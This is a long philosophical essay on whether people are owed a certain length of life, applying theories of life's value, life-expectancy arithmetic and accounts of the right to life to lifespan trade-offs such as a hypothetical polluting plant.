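# Whether a person is owed a certain length of life, and how to judge proposals that trade lifespan for other goods

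## What a lifespan trade-off is, and a case to test the answers on

A lifespan trade-off is a choice that leaves some people with fewer years of life than they could have had, in exchange for something else, such as money, pleasure, convenience, or more years for other people. Governments make such choices when they set pollution limits and drug budgets, hospitals when they run short of ventilators, and individuals when they take up smoking or a dangerous job. Much of the argument over which of these choices are acceptable depends on whether someone who dies at 40 was owed the missing years or was only unlucky.

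The way people ordinarily talk tends to fit the first answer. In *Intergenerational Equity* (1997), the health economist Alan Williams described a common feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, usually seventy years. On this view, people who fall short have been "cheated" and people who pass the mark are "living on borrowed time". The philosopher John Harris wrote in *The Value of Life* (1985) that it is always a misfortune to die when one wants to go on living, but it is a tragedy only when death comes early.

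The word "cheated" suggests that somebody did the cheating, and often nobody did. Suppose a woman dies at 40 of an inherited heart condition that no doctor could have found. Her bad luck does not settle whether anyone owed her anything. Some genotypes offer better prospects for longevity than others, as McMahan (1996) noted in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, and the philosopher Hausman holds that inequalities in health are not always unjust. But luck egalitarians hold, as Rahim (2024) explains in *Applying Luck Egalitarianism to Health Resource Allocation*, that inequalities are just when they result from a person's informed choices and unjust when they result from circumstances the person could not control. A luck egalitarian can therefore say that the woman was unlucky and that other people ought, for that reason, to have helped her if they could.

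Calling a death at 40 "premature" assumes that there is an age at which death would have come on time. *Combatting Covid-19* rejects any such age and holds that every death is premature if the person's meaningful life could have continued. Members of the public disagree about this too. *Access to novel drugs and therapeutics for children and youth* (Gauvreau, Wight and colleagues, 2023) reports on four citizen panels in Canada, with 45 people in all. One panellist said that a child has a right to as much "time on this Earth" as other people get. Participants in another deliberative study, *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, rejected the idea of a fair share of years as arbitrary and unfair. The two groups may disagree less than it seems, because the Canadians were discussing drugs for sick children and the others were discussing turning older patients away in a pandemic.

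### Four kinds of trade

It helps to keep four kinds of trade apart, because an argument that settles one of them often has no bearing on the others.

People sometimes give up years of their own lives. A man smokes, or works in a mine for the higher wage, or refuses chemotherapy that would give him three more bad months. He accepts an earlier death, or a higher risk of one, in exchange for something he prefers. The years he loses do not go to anyone else. Daily Philosophy's *What Is a Fair Share of Life?* points out that a person cannot give two years of life to a daughter the way he can give away a slice of cake. Since the man both makes the choice and bears the loss, the main moral question is whether he understood the risk and was free to refuse it.

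Other trades involve acts that shorten other people's lives. For example, a firm releases soot into air that its neighbours have to breathe. The firm may not want anyone to die, and may regret the deaths it foresees, but it makes money while its neighbours lose years of life. Their most natural complaint appeals to a negative right, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines as an entitlement to non-interference. The standard example is the right against assault.

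A government or insurer may instead decline to pay for longer lives, as when a health service turns down a cancer drug because it costs too much for the time it adds. Because the cancer causes the death, a patient who complains has to appeal to a positive right, an entitlement to have others provide something. When the Canadian panels discussed a common spending limit of $100,000 for each year of healthy life, one parent said that the idea of such a price on a child's life "just hurts you inside".

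In *Longevity*, MacLean (2024) defends a much broader refusal. He sees no justification for countries like the United States or Britain spending health care resources on adding to the normal lifespan, because he thinks a few more years rarely add value to a life that is already full. His argument concerns people who can already expect to reach about eighty. He calls Somalia's life expectancy of 51 an avoidable tragedy, mostly because it reflects infant deaths, malnourishment and curable disease.

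Finally, somebody may have to choose which of several people gets more time. Harris imagined two patients competing for a single place on a dialysis programme, a 70-year-old widower who lives alone and a 40-year-old mother of three. One of them will die whatever the hospital does. Sometimes both patients would live for a while, and the choice is about how much time each gets. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* includes a choice between giving five more years to a 40-year-old and giving six to a 70-year-old.

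Hospitals had to write rules for such choices during the COVID-19 pandemic, and *Systemising triage* compares the rules they worked from. The Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society put younger patients first when patients ranked similarly on clinical grounds. Pakistan's National Bioethics Committee listed five age ranges to compare. Belgium's bioethics committee and Spain's health ministry refused to use age this way, and the Spanish ministry considered it a violation of equal human dignity.

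Some real proposals do not fit neatly into one kind. A doctor who moves a ventilator from one patient to another is choosing who gets more time, and arguably is also shortening a life by an act. A government that licenses a polluting firm does not itself release the soot, but the firm could not lawfully release it without the licence.

### Value, claims and rights

Three terms for value recur in these disputes. A thing has *intrinsic value* when it is valuable because of what it is, whatever it leads to. It has *final value* when it is valuable for its own sake, even if that value comes from something else. It has *instrumental value* when it makes other valuable things possible.

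Writers often treat intrinsic and final value as the same thing. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, a paper that first appeared in 1983, argued that intrinsic value concerns where a thing's value comes from, while final value concerns whether people should value it as an end or as a means. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, give the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Her admirers may value it for its own sake, but its value comes from its history, and an identical dress from the same workshop would not have that value. Many philosophers still write "intrinsic" where Korsgaard would write "final". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) follows that older usage, so it helps to check which sense an author means by "the intrinsic value of life". Theories of life's value differ on whether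 a further year of life has value of its own or only makes room for other good things.

Value can also be *personal*, meaning good for someone, or *impersonal*, meaning good without being good for anyone in particular. MacLean's comparison of two imaginary worlds brings out the difference. Both have the same constant population, but people live to 80 in one and to 100 in the other. Over four centuries the shorter-lived world has room for about five lives for every four in the longer-lived one. Someone could hold that the extra twenty years are good for each person who gets them and still doubt that the longer-lived world is the better one. (MacLean doubts both.)

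A *claim* is a consideration in a person's favour that others owe it to that person to weigh, though other considerations can outweigh it. Legal theorists use the word more strictly. For them, one person has a claim on another only if the other has a duty to do the thing claimed, as an employer has a duty to pay wages. The philosopher John Broome, whose theory of fairness is the subject of *On Fairness and Claims* (2012), also describes a claim as a duty owed to a particular person. On his theory, fairness requires people to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, though other considerations can outweigh fairness. Broome holds that everyone has a claim to life, and *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* discusses this remark in criticising lotteries for treatment. If he is right, both of Harris's dialysis patients have a claim to the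 one place. The hospital cannot satisfy both, but in the looser sense of "claim" it need not wrong the patient it turns away, provided it gave that patient's claim its proper weight. A claim to life also does not settle how much life a person has a claim to.

A *right* is a claim strong enough that ordinary gains to others do not justify overriding it. Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps in a card game because they beat even worthwhile goals, such as increasing national wealth. If a man has a right that his neighbours not poison his well, the money they would save on waste disposal does not justify poisoning it. Rights in this sense need not be absolute. Many people who accept a right not to be killed would still allow the killing of one person to save a billion.

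### Counting years

*Life expectancy* is the average number of years left to people of a given age at stated death rates. The simplest case is a population in which everyone, at every age, has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. Call the average number of years left L, and count the year in which a person dies as a full year. Everyone then gets the coming year, and 39 out of 40 people come through it with the same prospects they had before. So

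L = 1 + (39/40) × L,

which gives L = 40. With any constant risk, life expectancy is one divided by the yearly risk, and cutting the risk to 1 in 80 would double it to 80 years.

Few people in this population get exactly the average. The chance of surviving n years is (39/40)^n, so about half of them die within 27 years and only about 36% live for another 40. Nearly two-thirds therefore get less than their life expectancy, so falling short of it cannot by itself show that someone was denied their due. Unlike the constant death rate in this example, real death rates are low for most of youth and climb steeply in old age.

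Life expectancy at birth is especially easy to misread. If three babies in ten die at birth and the other seven live to 70, life expectancy is 49, although nobody dies near that age. MacLean puts the American figure at 79.6 years and the figure for Europe under the Roman Empire at between 22 and 25, but the typical Roman adult did not die at 25.

A *life-year* is one year of one person's life, used as a unit for counting gains and losses. Harris compared a drug that would give 121,000 people one more month each with a drug that would give 1,000 people ten more years each. The first yields about 10,083 life-years and the second 10,000, so anyone who goes by the total alone has to prefer the first drug. Harris thought this bizarre. The total leaves out who gets the time and whether each person gets enough of it to do anything with.

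Quality-adjusted life-years, or *QALYs*, are years of life multiplied by a health score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Ten years at a score of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. Raising the score to 0.9 for those ten years would add 2 QALYs, the same as two extra years in full health. Williams's account of the measure, quoted in Holm's *The Contested Value of Life* (2024), also allows scores below zero for states worse than being dead. Holm also discusses Harris's objection that the multiplication gives people's lives unequal value. Saving someone for ten years at 0.7 yields fewer QALYs than saving someone else for ten years in full health, so a planner who maximises QALYs will favour the person who was healthier to begin with.

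Holm also distinguishes decisions about patients a doctor can identify from decisions about "statistical" lives. A *statistical death* is one that planners expect a policy to cause or prevent, though nobody can say whose it will be. Pollution rules nearly always concern statistical deaths.

### The plant

Imagine a region of one million people whose government may license a plant. The plant would bring in £60 million a year, but its pollution would kill an average of 20 residents a year.

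Sixteen of those 20 would be aged 80, and each would have lived 5 more years without the pollution. The other 4 would be aged 40, and each would have lived 40 more years. Nobody can say in advance who they will be.

### The order of the questions

Whoever decides on the licence should first ask what 5 more years are worth to a person of 80 and what 40 more are worth to a person of 40. They should then ask whether the pollution infringes anyone's right to life. If it does, the £60 million cannot justify the deaths in the way it might justify noise or an ugly view. If the plant wrongs the people it kills, someone also has to work out what the operator or the government owes for the lost years, which is difficult when the people who lost them are dead.

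Consent comes next, since people can waive claims they hold against others, and some residents might accept the risk for the income. Age comes after consent. The 4 residents aged 40 may have had a claim to reach a normal lifespan, which the 16 residents aged 80 had already passed. If so, the judge needs to know how much priority that claim gives them when other people have claims too. The judge should weigh the deaths against the money last, because the earlier answers determine how much each death counts and whether money may count against it at all.

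## Deciding what the lost time is worth: intrinsic and instrumental value

The simplest way to measure what the plant's victims would lose is to count years. The 20 people killed each year would lose 240 life-years, 80 of them among the 16 residents aged 80 and 160 among the 4 residents aged 40. The younger residents would therefore account for a fifth of the deaths but two-thirds of the loss. But this count treats every year as worth the same, whoever lives it and whatever it contains. Philosophers who agree that human life is valuable disagree about whether that is right, partly because they mean different things by "valuable".

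### Two distinctions

Korsgaard argues that the opposite of intrinsic value is *extrinsic* value, which comes from something else, and the opposite of instrumental value is *final* value, which a thing has when it is valued for its own sake. On her account, the common contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value is a mistake, because a thing can have final value that is also extrinsic. She found an example in Kant, who thought that people rightly want happiness for its own sake but that happiness is good only in someone with a good will. On this view, a contented torturer's happiness is not good.

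Suppose a woman of 80 wants to go on living for its own sake, with no particular project in mind. Her wish is some evidence that living has final value for her. But that value may come from what her days contain, so her wish is not evidence that living would still be good for her if her days contained nothing she cared about. Someone who thinks the value does come from what her days contain need not regard her life as merely a means to those things.

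Neither distinction settles whether the value is personal or impersonal, and the best-known secular defence of life's intrinsic value concerns the impersonal kind.

### Life as something sacred

In *Life's Dominion*, a book about abortion and euthanasia, Dworkin (1993) argued that nearly everyone, on either side of those disputes, regards human life as sacred. He meant that a life, once begun, has a value that does not depend on anyone's interests. Similarly, the destruction of a great painting is a shame even if nobody would have looked at it again. Dworkin traced this value to two kinds of creative "investment". Nature (or God) makes a new human being, and then parents, a culture and the person's own choices make that human being into a particular person.

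Dworkin denied that life is "incrementally good". People think the world should have more knowledge, but few think that the more human lives there are, the better. He used this to argue against the simple view that a death wastes life in proportion to the years it cuts off. If lost years were all that mattered, people would have as much reason to grieve over contraception as over a death, because both leave less life lived. An early abortion would also be worse than a late one, which almost nobody believes.

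Dworkin's alternative measure was *frustration*. He thought it worse for a teenage girl to die than for a baby to die, because the teenager and the people around her have already put so much into her life, and her death leaves most of it unfulfilled. He thought most people would find death more tragic as the age at death rises from birth to late childhood or early adolescence, equally tragic from then until at least very early middle age, and less tragic towards extreme old age. On this measure the deaths of the plant's 40-year-old victims are probably worse than those of its 80-year-old victims, but losing eight times as many years doesn't make them eight times worse.

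The natural law tradition reaches some similar conclusions for different reasons. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), John Finnis listed life among several basic goods, alongside knowledge and friendship, and held that these goods cannot be measured on a common scale. He saw life as part of a person's own flourishing, so its value is personal, unlike the value Dworkin had in mind. The legal scholar John Keown defends the inviolability of life, the principle forbidding the intentional killing of innocent people. He distinguishes it from vitalism, the doctrine that doctors must prolong life whatever the circumstances. On Keown's view, a doctor may stop a treatment that is futile or too burdensome, even if the patient will then die sooner.

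Dworkin's critics have mostly questioned his use of the word "intrinsic". According to den Hartogh (1997), in *The values of life*, Dworkin confused two meanings of the word. Something can be good for a person, and good as more than a means, or it can simply be good, without being part of anyone's well-being. Dworkin reasoned that a fetus has value from conception, and that this value must be intrinsic because it cannot consist in the fetus's wanting or enjoying anything. Den Hartogh answered that a fetus has no point of view, so its life is not yet good *for* it in any relevant sense, which leaves only impersonal value. But Dworkin also wanted the state to let people decide such matters for themselves. Den Hartogh thought that this kind of toleration covers only what is good in a person's own life, so a conservative who believes that abortion destroys something of impersonal value has no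 reason to accept it.

Dworkin has part of an answer. His comparisons with art, and his remark that the liberal judgment about very bleak lives is "impersonal", make it fairly clear which meaning he intended. On toleration, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued on Dworkin's behalf in The New York Review of Books that governments must take positions on people's rights, because that is what governments are for, but have no similar need to define controversial intrinsic values. Scanlon thought the argument promising, but wondered why ideas about the meaning of life should be harder for a state to enforce than ideas about justice.

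Korsgaard (2025) makes a more radical claim than den Hartogh, arguing in *Natural History of the Good* that everything good must be good for someone. If she is right, a death cannot waste impersonal value, and the shame Dworkin described must be a loss to somebody, such as the person who died or the people who loved her.

*Intrinsic Value and Investment* (2009) also objects that investment cannot give something intrinsic value. Korsgaard's first distinction helps to explain why. An investment is a fact about a thing's history, so any value that comes from it is extrinsic, like the value of Princess Diana's dress. Dworkin could accept this objection and say that lives have final value because of how they came about, without changing much else in his view.

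The paper also argues that Dworkin cannot separate sacred value from incremental value. If a life is good purely because of what it is, a second life with the same features would seem to add just as much good. The correction helps here too, because a life that never begins has no history and therefore no investment to frustrate.

Other critics doubt that people agree about life's value in the way Dworkin supposed. Christopher Belshaw, in *Abortion, value and the sanctity of life* (1997), granted that both sides of the abortion debate share the belief, but only in a very thin sense, and predicted that the agreement would disappear once anyone filled in the details. Rakowski, in *The Sanctity of Human Life*, a 1994 review of Dworkin's book, argued that the comparison with art does not explain what troubles most people about abortion. Some think God forbids it, and most of the others, he suggested,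 believe that a fetus has a moral claim related to the rights of the person it could become.

F. M. Kamm questioned both Dworkin's theory of intrinsic value and his use of it to explain the abortion dispute. Her essay appears in *Dworkin and his critics*, along with one by Rakowski and replies by Dworkin. In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin had pointed out that most opponents of abortion allow it when the mother's life is at risk, which they could not easily do if they gave the fetus a full right to life. This exception is evidence against a full right, but not against the weaker claim that Rakowski described.

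Much of this dispute is about embryos. All sides accept that people of 40 and 80 have interests and rights of their own, so someone judging the plant can leave many of its questions open.

### Being alive as a good for the person

In *Death* (2012), the philosopher Shelly Kagan compared a life to a container. On the *neutral container* theory, a life is worth to the person living it only what its contents are worth, meaning its pleasures, friendships and achievements minus its pains and failures. On a *valuable container* theory, the person also gets "extra positive points for the very fact that you are alive at all". Kagan distinguished modest versions, on which bad enough contents can outweigh this bonus, from a "fantastic" version on which no contents could, however bad.

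The choice matters most for years that are not going well. Suppose a frail woman of 80 has 5 years left, with contents worth 0.2 a year to her, and a healthy man of 40 has 40 years left, with contents worth 0.8 a year to him. On the neutral theory, she would lose 1 unit by dying now and he would lose 32. If each year of being alive adds a bonus of 0.3, she would lose 2.5 and he would lose 44, so his loss would be about 18 times hers instead of 32 times.

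The most influential statement of the valuable container theory is Nagel's *Death* (1970). In the journal version, Nagel called perception, desire, activity and thought "formidable benefits in themselves". In a later version he made the stronger claim that if we set aside the elements that make experience better or worse, what remains is "not merely neutral: it is emphatically positive". Life can therefore be worth living even when its contents are more bad than good.

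Nagel thought the added value of simply being alive comes from experience, not from organic survival. Almost everyone, he thought, would be indifferent between dying at once and falling into a coma for twenty years before dying without waking up. On his view, more experience is better than less, so Bach had more of this good than Schubert simply because he lived longer.

Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life*, tries to refute the whole family of valuable container theories by asking how the bonus grows with the length of a life. Let λ be the bonus and T the length of the life in years. The obvious proposal is that the bonus grows steadily:

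λ = a × T

An endless life that consisted only of neutral experiences of grey, with no pleasure, desire, knowledge or friendship, would have an infinite bonus. It would therefore be better than an excellent life that lasted nearly a quadrillion years. Lee thinks hardly anyone will accept this.

A defender could reply that every life gets the same bonus, whatever its length, so that λ = b. But then b has to be very large to outweigh the accumulated badness of a mildly bad life lasting 73 years, Lee's figure for life expectancy at birth. A one-minute life would get the same b, so it could contain almost as much badness as the 73-year life, at about 38 million times the intensity, and still be worth living.

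The best compromise is a bonus that rises with length but levels off:

λ = c × T / (T + n)

Here c is the most that being alive can ever contribute, and n is the number of years it takes to contribute half of that. If n is 73, a 73-year life gets a bonus of c/2, so a bad life of that length is barely worth living if its contents are worth just above −c/2. A good life of the same length, with contents as good as the bad life's are bad, is worth slightly less than c. That makes it worse than the endless grey life, which is worth c. A one-year life gets a bonus of c/74, so it can contain almost that much suffering and still be worth living, although its suffering per year is nearly twice that of the 73-year bad life. Raising n makes the result about the grey life worse, and lowering it makes the result about the short, terrible life worse.

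Lee also considers tying the bonus to variety of experience, but that would make a life of many different mild miseries worth living. He asks why, if only good experiences count toward the bonus, anyone should credit it to life itself instead of to those experiences.

The argument is strongest against a bonus large enough to make very unhappy lives worth living. Lee concedes that the results seem less odd if the bonus is tiny, but he thinks a tiny bonus makes the theory uninteresting. He may be dismissing it too quickly where choices between lifespans are concerned, since a small bonus that levels off could still make a patient's remaining years worth having if they would otherwise fall just short. A bonus that small would not support Nagel's phrase "emphatically positive", however.

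### Life as the condition of everything else

If being alive has no value of its own, life is a neutral container whose value depends on what it contains. Raz (2001), in *The value of staying alive*, argued that life is a precondition of anything being good for a person, and is itself normally good, but only conditionally. The value of staying alive depends on the activities, relationships and experiences that the extra time would contain, or perhaps on what one can reasonably expect it to contain. On these grounds Raz endorsed a version of Epicurus' saying that "death is nothing to us", though without Epicurus' premise that only sensations can be good or bad.

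James Rachels expressed a similar thought by distinguishing being alive, which is a biological condition, from having a life, which means having a history, with projects and attachments. Vasileiou (2013), in *An Investigation on the Moral Value of Life*, quotes his view that the importance of being alive is "derivative from the more fundamental importance of having a life". Dworkin drew on the same contrast when he noted that Greek used *zoe* for biological life and *bios* for a life as someone lives it, but he held that both were sources of value.

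Jonathan Glover argued in *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977) that life and consciousness matter only because other things that matter depend on them. He first observed that a permanent coma is, from the inside, indistinguishable from death, and that few people thinking about their own future would prefer it to death. He admitted he could not refute someone who still thought unconscious life valuable in itself. He then made the same argument about bare awareness.

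Nagel accepts the point about the coma, so he and Glover disagree only about the value of awareness with everything good and bad removed from it. It is hard to have reliable intuitions about such a state. Cholbi (2016), answering a question from the public, remarked that people who try to imagine "just being alive" as a good thing soon start mentioning pleasures and goals. But someone who agreed with Nagel could say the exercise is unfair, because being alive, in his sense, already includes perceiving and wanting things.

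### How large a loss death is

On the *deprivation account*, which Nagel's paper made prominent, death is bad for the person who dies because it takes away good things, not because being dead is unpleasant. The loss is the difference in value between the life the person had and the life they would have had without that death. On the neutral container theory, this is the value of the missing contents. On the valuable container theory, it also includes the missing bonus.

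The account gives a straightforward reason to think that Keats, who died at 24 in Nagel's telling, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82. It also implies that an infant who dies loses more than a young adult, because the earlier the death, the greater the loss. Many people find this hard to accept. In the graph that Dworkin supposes would represent public feeling, death becomes worse with age for the first decade or so of life.

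McMahan's (2002) *time-relative interest account*, in *The Ethics of Killing*, is meant to explain that feeling. He argues that how much a person has at stake in surviving depends on how good the future would be and on how closely memory, intention, belief and character link the person now to the one who would live it. In his example, a 20-year-old has a disease that will kill within five years. A treatment would add about sixty happy years, but it would erase every memory and replace the patient's character and values. Many people would hesitate to take it, although the deprivation account strongly favors it. McMahan suggests that an infant has a similarly weak link to the adult she would become.

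To compare the two accounts, suppose that people who die at 1, 20 or 40 would otherwise have lived to 80, that those who die at 80 would have lived to 85, and that every year is worth 1 unit to the person living it. McMahan offers no formula, so the connection scores here are invented. Each score is an average over the person's lost years, and a score of 1 means a connection as close as the one people have to themselves from one day to the next.

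| Age at death | Years lost | Loss on the deprivation account | Connection to the later self | Loss on the time-relative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 79 | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 0.8 | 48 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.9 | 36 |
| 80 | 5 | 5 | 0.95 | 4.75 |

Death at 1 is the worst of the four on the deprivation account, but on the time-relative account it is much less bad than death at 20. The time-relative ranking does not depend much on the exact scores. With these figures for the 20-year-old, the infant's loss is smaller than the 20-year-old's as long as her connection score is below about 0.61. Her loss would be as small as the 80-year-old's only if that score fell to 0.06.

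The two accounts hardly differ in the case of the plant. The 4 residents aged 40 bear 160 of 240 units on the deprivation account and 144 of 220 on the time-relative account, roughly two-thirds on both. The accounts would differ sharply over a pollutant that killed babies.

The time-relative account has trouble with choices that span a whole life. Suppose a child faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying at 1 and another 1 in 1,000 risk of dying at 20, and her parents can remove only one of them. Removing the earlier risk gives her more expected life, because she would lose 79 years by dying at 1 and 60 by dying at 20. But if the parents go by her time-relative loss at each death, they should remove the later risk, because that loss is 48 at age 20 and only 7.9 at age 1. McMahan could reply that the parents should judge both deaths from the child's present age. At 1 she is weakly connected to all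 her later years, so the comparison is 7.9 against 6, and they should again remove the earlier risk. This reply works, but it makes the verdict depend on when the judgment is made. A health planner choosing between programmes for infants and for young adults has no obvious moment to judge from.

The deprivation account has a different problem, which is deciding what the dead person would otherwise have had. In the plant example, the answer is stipulated as 5 years or 40, but Nagel worried about the general case. Human life has a natural limit when observed from the outside, so a man of 82 has little left to lose. Nagel thought that life seems to have no such limit from the inside, so death at any age cancels an open-ended future. He noted that a death at 80 would be a tragedy if people normally lived for a thousand years, and he did not think that such a death was harmless just because it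 is normal.

### From valuable lives to years owed

Suppose that human life does have intrinsic value. It still does not follow that anyone owes anyone more years.

If the value is impersonal, a death may be regrettable without wronging the person who dies. In his review, Scanlon gives the example of carving one's initials into the *Pietà*, which would desecrate it even if no living person lost anything. Rights and interests, however, belong to a different part of morality, which concerns what people owe to one another. Jeremy Waldron's review of Dworkin in the London Review of Books begins with conservationists who say that trees have rights. A forest can be valuable enough to deserve protection even if it is a mistake to say that loggers violate its rights.

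Impersonal value can even count against the person whose life it is. Scanlon mentions people who would keep a brain-dead patient on life support out of respect for life, although the patient had asked them not to. Others would not owe the patient those extra years.

Suppose instead that being alive is good for the person. Whether another year adds anything then depends on how the bonus grows. On the fixed version that Lee considers, someone who dies at 40 has already had the whole bonus, so another 40 years would not increase it. On the version that levels off, with n at 73, going from 40 to 80 adds about 0.169c and going from 80 to 85 adds about 0.015c. The younger person gains about eleven times as much bonus from eight times as much extra time. Every year counts equally only if the bonus grows steadily, and even then it does not follow that anyone is owed more years, just as a hospital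 does not owe nurses a longer holiday merely because it would be good for most of them.

The sanctity view does support equal protection. Dworkin insisted that how tragic a death is and how wrong it is to cause it are separate questions. He thought a young woman's death a greater waste than an old man's, but he also thought the murder of a depressed, disabled and disagreeable man in his eighties as heinous as any other. Keown's principle likewise protects a person with a week to live as firmly as one with sixty years. On either view, the plant's operator could not defend itself by saying that most of its victims were old. The next section discusses whether the operator violates anyone's right to life.

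Neither view implies that a person is owed a certain length of life. Dworkin came closest, because he described a natural course of life that ends "after a normal life span" and thought an earlier death frustrates what has gone into the life. But he used that span to measure waste, and he said he was not talking about justice, rights or fairness. Keown rejects vitalism, which leaves doctors free to stop prolonging some lives.

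On the neutral container theory, the worth of extra years depends on what would fill them, so two people with the same number of years ahead can have very different amounts to lose. If the 16 older residents could expect an average of 0.7 units a year and the 4 younger ones 0.9, the older group would lose 56 units and the younger group 144. The younger residents' share of the loss would rise from 67% to 72%.

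The theory does not imply that officials should protect frail or disabled people less, though many people will fear that such figures invite this. Lee points out that people may have a right to life because life enables them to obtain other goods, and such a right need not shrink when the goods are fewer. There is also reason to distrust outsiders' low scores. Dworkin, who was not a neutral container theorist, observed that people with severe disabilities often invest intensely in their own lives, and so do their families.

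The difficulty is even greater with the plant, because the deaths are statistical. The government cannot ask unidentified people what the next five years would hold for them, so the only version it could apply is Raz's suggestion that the value of staying alive may depend on what one can reasonably expect. It would have to use an average for residents of 80, which would be too low for some of those who die and too high for others.

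## Checking whether a right to life is infringed

Whether the plant's operator would wrong the 20 residents it killed each year depends on what their right to life requires of other people. The phrase "right to life" covers at least three different rights.

### Three rights with one name

In 1913 the American legal theorist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for four different relations between people. A *claim-right* is a claim in the strict legal sense, with a matching duty on somebody else. A person has a *liberty* to do something when she has no duty to refrain from it. Two swimmers who see the last lifebelt are each at liberty to grab it, because neither has a duty to leave it for the other. A person has a *power* when she can change people's rights and duties, for instance by consenting to an operation, which releases the surgeon from a duty not to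 cut her. She has an *immunity* when other people cannot change her rights.

A dispute over hijacked aircraft shows why immunities matter. Karhu's *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong* describes a 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court against a law that would have let the state shoot down hijacked passenger planes to stop terrorists using them as weapons. In Hohfeld's terms, the passengers had a claim-right that the state not kill them, and an immunity, because parliament could not take that claim-right away. Similarly, a government that licenses the plant gives the operator a legal liberty to pollute, but it does not follow that the government can cancel any moral claim-right the residents had.

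Most arguments about lifespan concern claim-rights, and the three that go by the name "right to life" impose quite different duties.

| Claim-right | Who has the duty | What the duty requires |
|---|---|---|
| Not to be killed | Everyone | Refraining from killing the person |
| To be rescued | Whoever is able to help at a reasonable cost | Acting to save the person from a danger |
| To be given the means to live | Usually the state | Supplying food, shelter or medicine |

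Everyone can respect everyone else's right not to be killed at the same time, since this usually only requires people to refrain from doing something. With the other two rights, one person's claim can conflict with another's, because ventilators and money are limited. A person who pushes a stranger into a canal breaches the first right, and a passer-by who ignores the shouting may breach the second. A council that never paid for a lifeguard has breached at most the third.

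### Thomson's argument

Thomson (1971), in *A Defense of Abortion*, granted for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person with a right to life, and asked what that right includes. She imagined that you wake up connected to a famous violinist with a fatal kidney ailment. His admirers have kidnapped you because only you have the right blood type. He will recover if he uses your kidneys for nine months, but he will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson thought that staying would be very kind of you but that you would not have to, and that this is even clearer if he needs nine years.

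The violinist therefore has no right to everything he needs to stay alive. In another of her examples, only the touch of Henry Fonda's cool hand can save a sick woman's life, but she still has no right to have him fly across the country to touch her.

Some people hold a stricter view, on which the right to life is only a right not to be killed. Thomson pointed out that the violinist is a problem for this view too, because unplugging yourself kills him. She suggested that the right to life is a right not to be killed *unjustly*. Since you never gave the violinist a right to your kidneys, unplugging yourself is not unjust. Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy* (2023), a set of student notes, lists Thomson's reading last of five possible ones, the first being a right to whatever you need to live.

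Thomson thought it would be indecent, though not unjust, to refuse the violinist the use of your kidneys if he needed them for only an hour. On her view, a person can have a duty to rescue someone who has no right to the rescue. Many philosophers disagree, and think a drowning child has a right to help from a passer-by who would only get wet. This disagreement matters less for the plant than for hospital budgets.

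She admitted that her formula risks circularity. It prohibits unjust killing without specifying which killings are unjust, so people need a separate account of who is entitled to what. Unplugging the violinist is not unjust because you have a prior claim to your own body. The same reasoning counts against the plant's operator, because the residents are not using anything that belongs to the operator, and its soot enters their lungs without their permission. The residents are closer than the operator to the position of the kidnapped kidney donor.

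In later work Thomson distinguished *infringing* a right, which means doing something its holder has a right that you not do, from *violating* it, which means infringing it wrongly. In Joel Feinberg's standard example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. He infringes the owner's rights, and most people would say he acts permissibly, but he still owes the owner for the furniture. Anyone who accepts the distinction can say that the plant infringes the residents' right to life and then ask whether anything justifies it.

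Robert Nozick reached a conclusion close to Thomson's through an argument about property. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he objected to a general right to life because keeping people alive takes materials and labour that others may already have rights over. The objection depends on his view that existing holdings are mostly legitimate. Even if that view is right, the objection doesn't show that nobody has a right to medicine. A patient who has paid into a public health service for decades may well have a right to treatment, though it comes from the service's rules and her contributions, not from the right to life alone.

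### Side constraints, and killing as against letting die

If people have a right not to be killed, one way to take that right seriously is to aim for as few violations of it as possible. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. He held that rights are *side constraints*, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations. If a gangster will murder five people unless you murder one, aiming for the fewest violations favours committing the murder, but Nozick's view forbids it.

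Nozick's reason was that people live separate lives. One person may accept a painful operation because the same person benefits later, but when one person dies for the good of others, nothing compensates the one who died. He deliberately left open whether the constraints are absolute or give way to prevent a catastrophe. Critics such as Samuel Scheffler find it puzzling to consider killing so terrible and yet forbid an act that would lead to fewer killings. The usual reply is that each of us has a duty to each person not to kill them, rather than a duty to minimize killings overall. I think this reply is more a statement of the view than an argument for it, though there may be no better argument available.

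The "survival lottery", which Harris proposed in 1975 as a challenge to ordinary views, shows the practical difference. Everyone gets a number, and when two patients need organs, a draw picks a healthy person to die and supply them. If all three are 40 and anyone who survives will live to 80, each draw loses 40 life-years and saves 80. Someone who cares only about the number of life-years or deaths has to support the lottery, while someone who accepts side constraints has to reject it.

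Harris's argument depends on treating killing and letting die as morally equivalent. James Rachels defended that equivalence, also in 1975, with two cases. In the first, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. In the second, a man goes in intending to do the same, finds that the child has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man no better than the first, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not in itself matter morally.

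Most people agree with him about the two men. But both are equally malicious, and the second could have saved the child with no effort, so comparing them may hide a difference that matters in other cases. A ban on killing leaves people free to live almost however they like, while an equally strict duty to prevent deaths would use up most of their time and money. This is a good reason to treat killing as harder to justify in general than letting someone die, even if it doesn't excuse the second man.

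### Why the right is not to a number of years

The right to life does not seem to be a right to a certain number of years. Suppose a woman will die of cancer tomorrow and her nephew poisons her today. If her right were to a certain number of years, he would have taken only about a day from her. Killing a healthy 40-year-old with 40 years left would take 14,610 days and so be 14,610 times as bad, which hardly anyone believes. And if she was owed 80 years and had already lived 85, her nephew would not have infringed her right at all.

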